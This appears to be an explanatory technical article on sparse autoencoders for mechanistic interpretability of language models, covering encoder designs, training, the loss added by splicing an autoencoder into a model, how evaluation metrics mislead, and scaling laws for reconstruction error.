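# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models: reconstruction loss, training cost and the alternatives to working after training

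## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it is trained on a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of components, each of which ideally stands for something a person can name. Researchers train it on the activations of a language model that has already been trained. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a neural network has learned. The rewritten state is only an approximation, so a language model that runs on it predicts text less accurately. Training good autoencoders for large models also takes a great deal of computing power.

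### Tokens, layers and loss

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for that token, called its activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in much of the early work, this vector has 512 entries. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer takes its input from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output back to that vector. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately through a row of units called neurons.

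Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text and measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two sets of predictions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each possible next token, weighted by the first set's probabilities. It is zero only when the two sets are identical.

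### Why single neurons are hard to read

Trying to interpret a language model by looking at what activates each neuron mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a small model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

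The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition by training a tiny model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

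Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. This interference does little harm if features are rare, since few of them are on at once and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false signals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two features share a single dimension, any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer.

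Large language models may work this way, but this is a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far their toy results carry over. If they do work this way, the features are in the activations as directions that do not line up with neurons, and the task is to find them. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. Given many vectors, the aim is to find a large set of directions such that any one vector can be rebuilt from a few of them. The dictionary can be wide because a body of text contains many concepts, and the code for each token can be sparse because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a single sentence contains very few.

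Two groups applied the idea to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, followed up an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge and worked mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models. A month later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 components. They had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up. They chose an autoencoder over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot read. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar to the model's.

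### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with n entries. The SAE has m latents, with m usually much larger than n; m is the dictionary width. The encoder computes a strength for each latent:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix with one row per latent, and b and c are learned offsets (biases). The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = Dz + b

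Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is b plus a weighted sum of directions. Most entries of z should be zero, and the average number of nonzero entries per token is the SAE's L0. Early papers called the learned components "features", which is also the word for the concepts they may or may not match. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents an open collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, uses "latent" for the component to distinguish it from the concept.

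Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this quantity small, on average, over a large set of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sum on the right is the L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of each latent, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Halving every strength and doubling every column of D would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues hold each column to length one. Cunningham and colleagues also made E and D transposes of each other, but Bricken and colleagues found that separate matrices did better, because the encoder can then adjust the directions of its rows to tell similar latents apart. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review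 of 138 studies, still gives reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty as the common objective.

### A worked example

Take an activation with three entries, x = (2, −0.5, 1), and a dictionary of six latents with these directions, all of length one:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- d₅ = (0, −0.6, 0.8)
- d₆ = (−0.8, 0, 0.6)

To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder use the same six directions with all biases set to zero. For each direction, the encoder multiplies x by the direction entry by entry and adds the products. For d₅ that gives (−0.6 × −0.5) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.1. The six results, in order, are 2, −0.5, 1, 0.8, 1.1 and −1.

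If we keep only the two largest latents, d₁ at 2 and d₅ at 1.1, and set the others to zero, the decoder returns 2d₁ + 1.1d₅ = (2, −0.66, 0.88). The leftover is x − x̂ = (0, 0.16, 0.12), and its squared length is 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04. The squared length of x is 5.25, so two of the six latents account for more than 99% of it. If the rest of the language model had to run on the copy x̂, it would not receive the leftover.

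Keeping more latents can increase the reconstruction error. A plain ReLU would pass all four positive values, and the squared error would rise to 1.24, because d₃ and d₅ point in similar directions and the decoder would add much of the same content twice. An encoder therefore needs a way to select which latents to keep.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU

With a ReLU, we can adjust only the bias. Subtracting 1 from all six values in the example silences d₃ and d₄, as it should, but it also cuts d₁ from 2 to 1 and d₅ from 1.1 to 0.1. A trained encoder would find better weights than these hand-picked ones, but the problem remains. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with its own toy model how a ReLU either lets false positives through or understates the latents that are truly active.

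| Rule | Active latents (strength) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | d₁ (2), d₃ (1), d₄ (0.8), d₅ (1.1) | 1.24 |
| ReLU, bias of −1 | d₁ (1), d₅ (0.1) | 2.04 |
| TopK with k = 2 | d₁ (2), d₅ (1.1) | 0.04 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.05 | d₁ (2), d₅ (1.1) | 0.04 |

The L1 penalty makes this worse. Suppose there is one latent and its correct strength is 1. Training picks the strength a that minimises (a − 1)² + λa, which is a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE learns a strength of 0.5, even though a strength of 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. This effect is called shrinkage, and it occurs however many latents are active, because the penalty depends on their size as well as their number. In the worked example, a λ of 0.4 would take 0.2 off both active latents and triple the error, from 0.04 to 0.12. Latents whose correct strength is below λ/2 are set to zero. Wright and Sharkey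 (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, found shrinkage in every layer of Pythia-70M but the last, with reconstructions that averaged less than 90% of the length of the originals.

The remedy is to separate detecting which latents are present from estimating how strong they are, since the ReLU encoder does both together. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) did this by adding a gate to the encoder and applying the L1 penalty only to the gate. Two simpler designs have since become common.

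TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, adopted it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Since k fixes the sparsity directly, the loss is just reconstruction error, with no penalty to cause shrinkage and no λ to tune. In their tests, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at equal sparsity, and the gap grew with dictionary width. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. A variant called BatchTopK shares one budget across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary between them.

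JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass unchanged and values below it become zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, whatever their strength, which again removes the cause of shrinkage. Because this number changes in steps, a tiny change in θ usually leaves the loss unchanged and gives the optimiser no slope to follow. *Jumping Ahead* instead uses the average loss over many activations, which does vary smoothly with θ. It estimates the slope of that average from the values in a narrow window around θ, a technique known as a straight-through estimator. In effect, θ rises as long as zeroing the activations just above it adds less to the reconstruction error than it removes from the penalty.

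On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity, and often slightly better. Both produced more latents that fire on over a tenth of all tokens than the gated design did. These latents tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000. The choice between TopK and JumpReLU seems to matter little compared with moving away from the L1 penalty.

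### From raw text to labelled latents

The procedure has changed little since 2023. Researchers choose a layer, run a large body of text through the language model with its weights frozen, and save the activation for each token. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages and saved the activations for 250 tokens from each, 10 billion in total. They shuffled these so that every training batch mixed many texts. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and rescaled the activations to a standard size so that one setting of λ works across layers.

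The SAE then trains on the stored vectors like any other small network. Bricken and colleagues took a million steps of 8,192 activations each and never repeated one, having found that more data made the latents subjectively sharper. Nothing in this loss refers to the text or to the language model's predictions. The SAE sees only vectors, and its only tasks are to copy them and to be sparse. (Training on the model's output instead is a later development.)

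The most common problem is that latents die. A latent that stops firing gets no signal to improve and takes up space for the rest of the run. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead latents and reset them to point at activations the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

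Training produces a numbered list of directions without names. To label them, Cunningham and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages on which a latent fired strongly and asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A latent labeled "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, while one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. These scores are modest, but on average the latents scored higher than neurons and the other decompositions in the comparison, clearly in the early layers and barely in the last.

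A good label describes when a latent is active, but it doesn't show that the language model uses the latent. As a further reason for caution, Shi and colleagues cite SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Intervening on a latent gives better evidence that the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When they removed the latent from the activations, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

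### Working after training, and what it costs

An SAE is trained post hoc, on the activations of a model whose training is finished and whose weights stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier attempts to build sparsity into a network through its architecture or training. The post-hoc approach is attractive because anyone with access to a model's activations can train an SAE on them, and the developer doesn't have to sacrifice any of the model's performance.

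The first drawback of using a trained SAE is a loss of accuracy. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's copy, which is called splicing in, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47 nats. Some of what the model computes was in the part of the residual stream that the SAE failed to reproduce, so studying the latents could not reveal it.

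SAEs also take compute to train. Those for Pythia took less than an hour each on a single graphics processor. Bricken and colleagues estimated that applying the same approach to an MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, with a hundred latents per neuron, would require an autoencoder of about 20 billion parameters. Many of its latents would activate so rarely that it might need a large share of the language model's own training text to learn them. They thought it plausible that training such an autoencoder would take more compute than training the model it was meant to explain.

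## Measuring the loss caused by splicing in an autoencoder

Splicing an SAE into a language model raises the model's loss, and the size of the increase measures how much the SAE leaves out. In Pythia-70M, for example, the loss rose by 0.47 nats. There are several ways to turn this increase into a score, and the same SAE can look nearly perfect on one score and poor on another.

### The splicing test

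The procedure behind the Gemma Scope results is typical:

1. Take text that the SAE did not train on and cut it into sequences. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all.
2. Run the unmodified model on the text and record its cross-entropy loss at every token.
3. Run the model again on the same text. At the chosen layer, replace each activation x with the SAE's copy x̂ and let the remaining layers compute from the copy.
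4. Average each set of losses, leaving out padding and the special start and end tokens.
5. Subtract the original average from the spliced one. The difference is the loss gap. Report it together with the SAE's L0 on the same tokens.

A loss gap means little without the L0. An SAE that can use as many latents as the activation has entries could copy the activation almost exactly, bringing the gap close to zero without making the activation any easier to read. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained several SAEs of each width with different sparsity penalties and plotted the gap against L0. Dictionary width matters too. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token, by giving every possible activation its own latent, but that such a dictionary would be of no interest.

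*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) applies the same protocol to Gemma 3, a newer family of Google models with up to 27 billion parameters. Like the first Gemma Scope paper, it warns that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

### Four scores

| Score | Calculation | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Squared distance between x and x̂, divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation | 0 |
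| Loss gap | Loss with the SAE minus loss without it | 0 nats |
| KL divergence | Divergence of the spliced model's next-token probabilities from the original model's | 0 nats |
| Loss recovered | 1 − (loss gap with the SAE ÷ loss gap with activations set to zero) | 100% |

Reconstruction error takes the least compute of these measures, because it doesn't require a second run of the language model. Papers often report it as the fraction of variance unexplained, or as one minus that fraction, called variance explained. But it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how much the model uses that variation.

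This weakness can be severe. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values caused a single direction to hold between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, that direction held about 99.89%. Their SAEs reconstructed it almost exactly but failed to reconstruct 33% of the variance in all the other directions. Because those directions held only about 0.11% of the total variance, the SAEs still explained 99.96% of it.

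The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of autoencoders. When Delisle and Tan rescaled the activations before training to even out the variance between directions, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 39%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its former value. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, describes a similar divergence across model sizes. At fixed sparsity, variance explained in the middle layers can rise with model size because the activations vary more, even as the spliced model's behaviour differs more from the original's.

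The loss gap avoids this problem because it measures the effect on predictions. But it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, both models have the same loss and the gap is zero, even though the KL divergence is 0.42 nats because the other two probabilities differ. Over a long text the two measures tend to be closer, and if the original model's probabilities matched the true frequencies exactly, the average loss gap would equal the average KL divergence. KL divergence is the better measure of whether the SAE preserves the original model's behavior, including its mistakes, but the loss gap is easier to relate to how good the model is.

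### How zeroed activations inflate "loss recovered"

A gap of 0.2 nats is hard to judge without a baseline. The "loss recovered" metric provides one by setting all the activations at the chosen layer to zero and treating the resulting loss as 0%. But zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model deletes everything the earlier layers computed, including the identity of the current token, so the later layers receive an input unlike any in their training.

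A model might have a loss of 2.0 nats, which rises to 2.2 with an SAE spliced in and to 12.0 with the activations zeroed. These numbers and the others in the table are illustrative.

| Source of the predictions | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 100% |
| Original model with the SAE | 2.2 | 98% |
| A much weaker language model | 3.0 | 90% |
| Overall token frequencies, ignoring context | 7.0 | 50% |
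| Original model with zeroed activations | 12.0 | 0% |

The SAE recovers 1 − 0.2/10 = 98% of the loss. A far weaker model would score 90%, and a program using only token frequencies would score 50%, so the whole difference between a good language model and a mediocre one falls within the top tenth of the scale. Replacing each activation with the average activation, instead of with zeros, gives a less extreme baseline. If that raised the loss to 7.0, the SAE's score would drop to 96%, which still makes the SAE look better than it is.

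The baseline also distorts comparisons between parts of a model. Zeroing the output of one MLP block raises the loss much less than zeroing the residual stream, because the rest of the residual stream passes around the block. If zeroing an MLP output raises the loss by 0.5 nats and splicing in an SAE raises it by 0.05, the SAE recovers 90%. This score is lower than that of the residual-stream SAE in the table, even though the MLP SAE adds only a quarter as much loss.

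The score is fine for ranking SAEs at the same layer of the same model on the same text, since it is only the loss gap on another scale. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports it for Pythia-70M as one of three main measures. For the residual stream, however, the score is close to worthless as an absolute measure of how much of a model an SAE has captured.

### Converting the gap into training compute

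Gao and colleagues trained OpenAI's largest published SAE, which has 16 million latents, on the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. The SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By this measure, splicing in the SAE was equivalent to losing 90% of that compute.

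The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If zeroing the activations raised the loss by 10 nats, as in the illustration, recovering 98.2% of that would leave a gap of 0.18 nats, and near the frontier, closing a gap that size can take many times more compute. Gao and colleagues mention the 98.2% in a footnote, "for completeness", and argue that the compute equivalent is the more natural measure.

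To estimate it, we need a scaling curve, which relates the loss of a family of models to the compute used to train them. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are fitted constants. If the original model has loss L and the spliced model has loss L′, the spliced model is equivalent to one trained with this fraction of the compute:

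f = ((L − E) / (L′ − E))^(1/α)

The result is sensitive to the curve. For the illustrative losses of 2.0 and 2.2, the fraction of compute is (2.0/2.2)²⁰, or about 15%, with E = 0 and α = 0.05, but about 3% with E = 1.7 and α = 0.15. A usable estimate therefore requires smaller models from the same family, tested on the same text, with losses close to that of the spliced model. The same gap in nats also corresponds to different fractions of compute for different models. On the curve with E = 0, a gap of 0.2 nats corresponds to 38% for a model with an original loss of 4.0, compared with 15% for one with an original loss of 2.0.

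Recent papers seldom report this score. McDougall and colleagues give loss gaps and reconstruction errors for Gemma 3, but no compute equivalent. Delisle and Tan's measurements allow a rough estimate for an older model, Pythia-6.9B. Its loss on their text was 2.967 nats, and splicing an SAE into its middle layer added 0.238, for a total of 3.205. Pythia-1.4B had a loss of 3.190 without an SAE, so the larger model with the SAE did slightly worse than a model a fifth of its size.

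The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, so compute is roughly proportional to size, and the spliced model performs like one trained with a little under 1.4/6.9, or 20%, of the original's compute. A straight line through the two models' losses, plotted against the logarithm of compute, gives about 18%. This estimate is probably too high, because Pythia-1.4B trained on far more text than is efficient for its size, and a better-balanced model could have reached the same loss with less compute. On the other hand, the SAE was modest, with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and was trained on five million activations. The 18% and 10% figures don't show that this SAE is better than OpenAI's, since the models, texts, layers and curves all differ.

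The score has other limits. Calculating it requires a series of smaller models, which outsiders usually don't have for a proprietary system. Scores are also hard to compare between parts of a model, since an SAE on one attention block's output may show a small compute loss because that block contributes little. And two models with equal loss need not have the same abilities. A small model is somewhat worse at many things, while a large model with an SAE might keep most of its abilities and lose a few completely. The compute equivalent gives the size of the damage in units people can judge, but finding out which abilities the model has lost would require testing it on particular tasks.

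### Why equal reconstruction errors do unequal damage

The later layers of a model respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others. For a small error e = x̂ − x, the KL divergence is approximately ½eᵀFe, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in each direction. Suppose the activation has two entries and F is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. The errors (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) have the same squared length, 0.04, but the first gives a KL divergence of 0.2 nats and the second gives 0.002. Training an SAE only on reconstruction error penalizes both errors equally.

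The increase in loss also depends on where the autoencoder is spliced in. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same fraction of variance unexplained in the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, but splicing into the residual stream consistently raised the loss more. They suggest that each MLP or attention block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in its output is a small error in what later layers receive.

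They saw another mismatch when they used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to reconstruct the activations of the version tuned for chat. The loss gap was almost as small as with SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but the reconstruction error compared less favourably. They tentatively suggest that tuning adds chat-specific features that change the activations but have little effect on next-token prediction.

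In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size, using residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small and about two million tokens. Gurnee compared replacing each activation with the SAE's reconstruction to replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random points, depending on the layer, and about two to four times the rise in loss. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

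Shrinkage did not explain the result. Errors building up across a passage did not explain it either, since replacing a single token's activation still gave more than twice the divergence. Many reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, but others were much worse. Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that reducing reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful.

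Later work suggests that the random points were too easy a comparison. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the test in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and confirmed the original finding. But Gurnee's random errors had no preferred direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore took the difference between two activations unrelated to the one they were changing and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. They did this with both real activations and random vectors that had the same mean and covariance.

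These matched errors did much more damage than directionless noise. At layer 6, SAEs at several sparsity levels caused nearly the same KL divergence as the errors drawn from random vectors. The match was looser at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim say this difference between layers still needs explaining. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) later described the excess as having disappeared, which slightly overstates the evidence. A fairer reading is that SAE errors are about as harmful as other changes of the same size that resemble natural variation, which makes the errors less mysterious but doesn't reduce the damage to the model.

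A model may tolerate noise in random directions so well because it corrects small errors. In a report on activation plateaus in GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) note that toy models of superposition seem to require some form of error correction to handle interference between overlapping features. Small changes to GPT-2's activations do have little effect at first, and the output starts to change sooner when the activation moves towards another real activation than when it moves in a random direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) adds evidence of this greater sensitivity. If the model does filter out noise, it might still fail to filter out an SAE error that resembles a real change of content.

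Engels and colleagues looked for differences within the error, using SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation, which split each error into a predictable part and a remainder. The map typically captured about half of the error. When they added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss gap closed roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the predictable part. At least when the error is divided this way, no small component causes most of the added loss.

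Reconstruction error is still a reasonable guide to the loss gap within one design. Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary width while holding L0 fixed and found that both the loss gap and the KL divergence followed a clean power law in reconstruction error. The relation differs between designs. On GPT-2 small, their TopK SAEs gave a smaller loss gap than SAEs with other activation functions at the same reconstruction error.

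### Why published gaps are hard to compare

Papers often use the same name for different quantities. "Loss recovered" is usually measured against a baseline of zeroed activations, but *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* includes a version that divides by the original model's loss. With the illustrative losses of 2.0 and 2.2, this version gives 90% instead of 98%. Engels and colleagues report the percentage of loss recovered by adding part of the error back, with 0% defined as the model with the SAE already in place.

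Reconstruction error varies in the same way. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, without squaring either. For the three-entry activation in the earlier worked example, this gives 8.7%, while the ratio of squared lengths is 0.8%. Rescaling the activations also affects the error. Gao and colleagues normalise each activation before computing the error. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total error on the original activations, but only 1.03 times the total error on the normalised ones.

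The loss gap also depends on the text used to measure it. Lieberum and colleagues tested the same SAEs on several parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The gap was smallest on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and largest on the proceedings of the European Parliament, which are in many languages. They suspect that the SAEs did badly on the proceedings because they were trained mostly on English text.

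SAEs tend to look better when tested on short passages. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a sequence, then rises quickly, and keeps rising for some time in the residual stream. The loss gap also seemed slightly smaller at the start, although the measurements were noisy. Delisle and Tan cut their texts at 128 tokens, and Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64, which they acknowledge may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage to avoid the easy ones. Even a single position can matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

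Papers also use different layers. Gao and colleagues worked five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, while Delisle and Tan used the middle of each model. Sparsity levels may differ too. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have target L0s from 10 to 150, and a larger gap at an L0 of 10 may be a better result than a smaller one at 150. TopK SAEs can match another SAE's L0 exactly, but SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty can only come near it. Gao and colleagues therefore had to interpolate between the sparsity levels that the other designs reached to compare them with TopK at an L0 of 128.

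## How the loss depends on dictionary width, sparsity and model size

Training an SAE requires choosing its width n and the number of latents k that can be active on a token. Raising either lowers the reconstruction error, with diminishing returns, and the error seems to level off well above zero. The error also depends on the size of the language model and on which layer, and which part of that layer, the activations come from.

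### The fitted law

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 until they converged, and fitted this formula to their errors:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is the normalised reconstruction error, so L = 0.42 means the SAE leaves 42% of the variance unexplained. The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

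For any fixed k, this is a power law in n plus a constant. At k = 32, ln k is 3.466. The exponent on n is then −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.163, the multiplier is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) = 1.49, and the constant is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) = 0.20:

L(n, 32) = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Widening the dictionary 128-fold, from 131,072 to 16.8 million latents, reduces the power-law term from 0.22 to 0.10 and the total error from 0.42 to 0.30. That removes more than half of the error that depends on width, but only 29% of the total. Each doubling takes about 11% off the power-law term, so a total of 0.25 would require about a billion latents.

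The 0.30 figure is an extrapolation. OpenAI lacked the compute to train its 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so Gao and colleagues could not include it in the series.

The same formula gives these errors for other choices of k:

| Width | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Constant term alone | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

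At a width of 131,072, doubling k from 32 to 64 lowers the error about as much as quadrupling the width. Doubling k gives a reader twice as many latents to interpret on every token, while a wider dictionary takes more compute to train. Extra width helps more when k is larger, because γ is negative. The exponent on n goes from −0.163 at k = 32 to −0.221 at k = 128.

The law holds only while k is small compared with the number of entries in the activation. As k approaches that number, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the k directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every token. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, Gao and colleagues saw signs of this at k = 256 and saw it clearly at k = 512. Extra width then reduced the error much less, and the latents were harder to interpret.

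### What the constant term might be

The formula fitted the data much worse without a constant term. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need the constant, since an autoencoder only copies its input and a large enough one could copy it perfectly. A language model's loss, by contrast, can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error from less structured components falls more slowly with width. Pure noise would be the extreme case. When they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, the error fell with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. Halving the error requires a dictionary about 14 times wider at −0.26 and 33 million times wider at −0.04. The error from a noise-like component would therefore look constant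 at any width anyone could train, so the "irreducible" error may be reducible in principle but only at impractical widths.

Engels and colleagues call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". As in their test of the loss gap, they split each error into linear error, which a linear map can predict from the activation, and nonlinear error, which is the remainder. They did this for publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting each map on 150,000 tokens and testing it on another 97,000. An SAE that entirely ignored one direction would have a purely linear error, because the missing part would be a linear function of the activation.

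The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear function of the activation predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Wide SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as narrow ones.

The linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, but at the middle layers the nonlinear error did not. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, the fraction of variance unexplained followed

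0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

while the nonlinear part stayed at about 0.12. According to this curve, going from 16,384 latents to a million lowers the total from 0.31 to 0.22, and the nonlinear share of the error rises from about two fifths to more than half. Some linear error, about 0.06, would remain even at unlimited width. The constant of 0.186 is very close to the 0.19 that the GPT-4 formula gives for k = 60, although the models and the ways of normalising activations differ, so this may be a coincidence.

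If the nonlinear error consisted of rare features that the SAE had not yet learned, a new SAE should be able to find them. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the nonlinear part of the error and another on the linear part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest. It is stronger evidence against unlearned features that the nonlinear error did not shrink as SAEs got wider, but it did shrink somewhat at other layers, where there were few SAEs to test.

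Engels and colleagues kept the trained decoders but replaced the encoder with a slower, better search algorithm that chose the active latents and their strengths for each token. This lowered the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the model were slightly more useful, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) extends this analysis to SAEs specialised in clinical text. It reports that, on Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and that a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. Narrowing the range of text thus seems to remove linear error, much as widening the dictionary does. McDougall and colleagues still list finding truly nonlinear features as an open problem.

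### Curved activations and differences between layers

Some of the remaining error may come from the shape of the set of activations. For example, researchers have found that language models represent some cyclic concepts as circles, which no small set of straight directions can trace. More generally, activations may lie near a curved surface, called a manifold. A few active latents can match a small flat patch of this surface, but the surface bends away from the patch.

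*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It fitted a width law to each layer and estimated the curvature of the activations there. Without a constant term, the size of the exponent at k = 50 ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 across three layers of the 2B model, so doubling the width would remove about 8% of the error at one layer and 15% at another. With a constant term, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 in size at all three layers, so nearly all of the difference between layers was in the constant.

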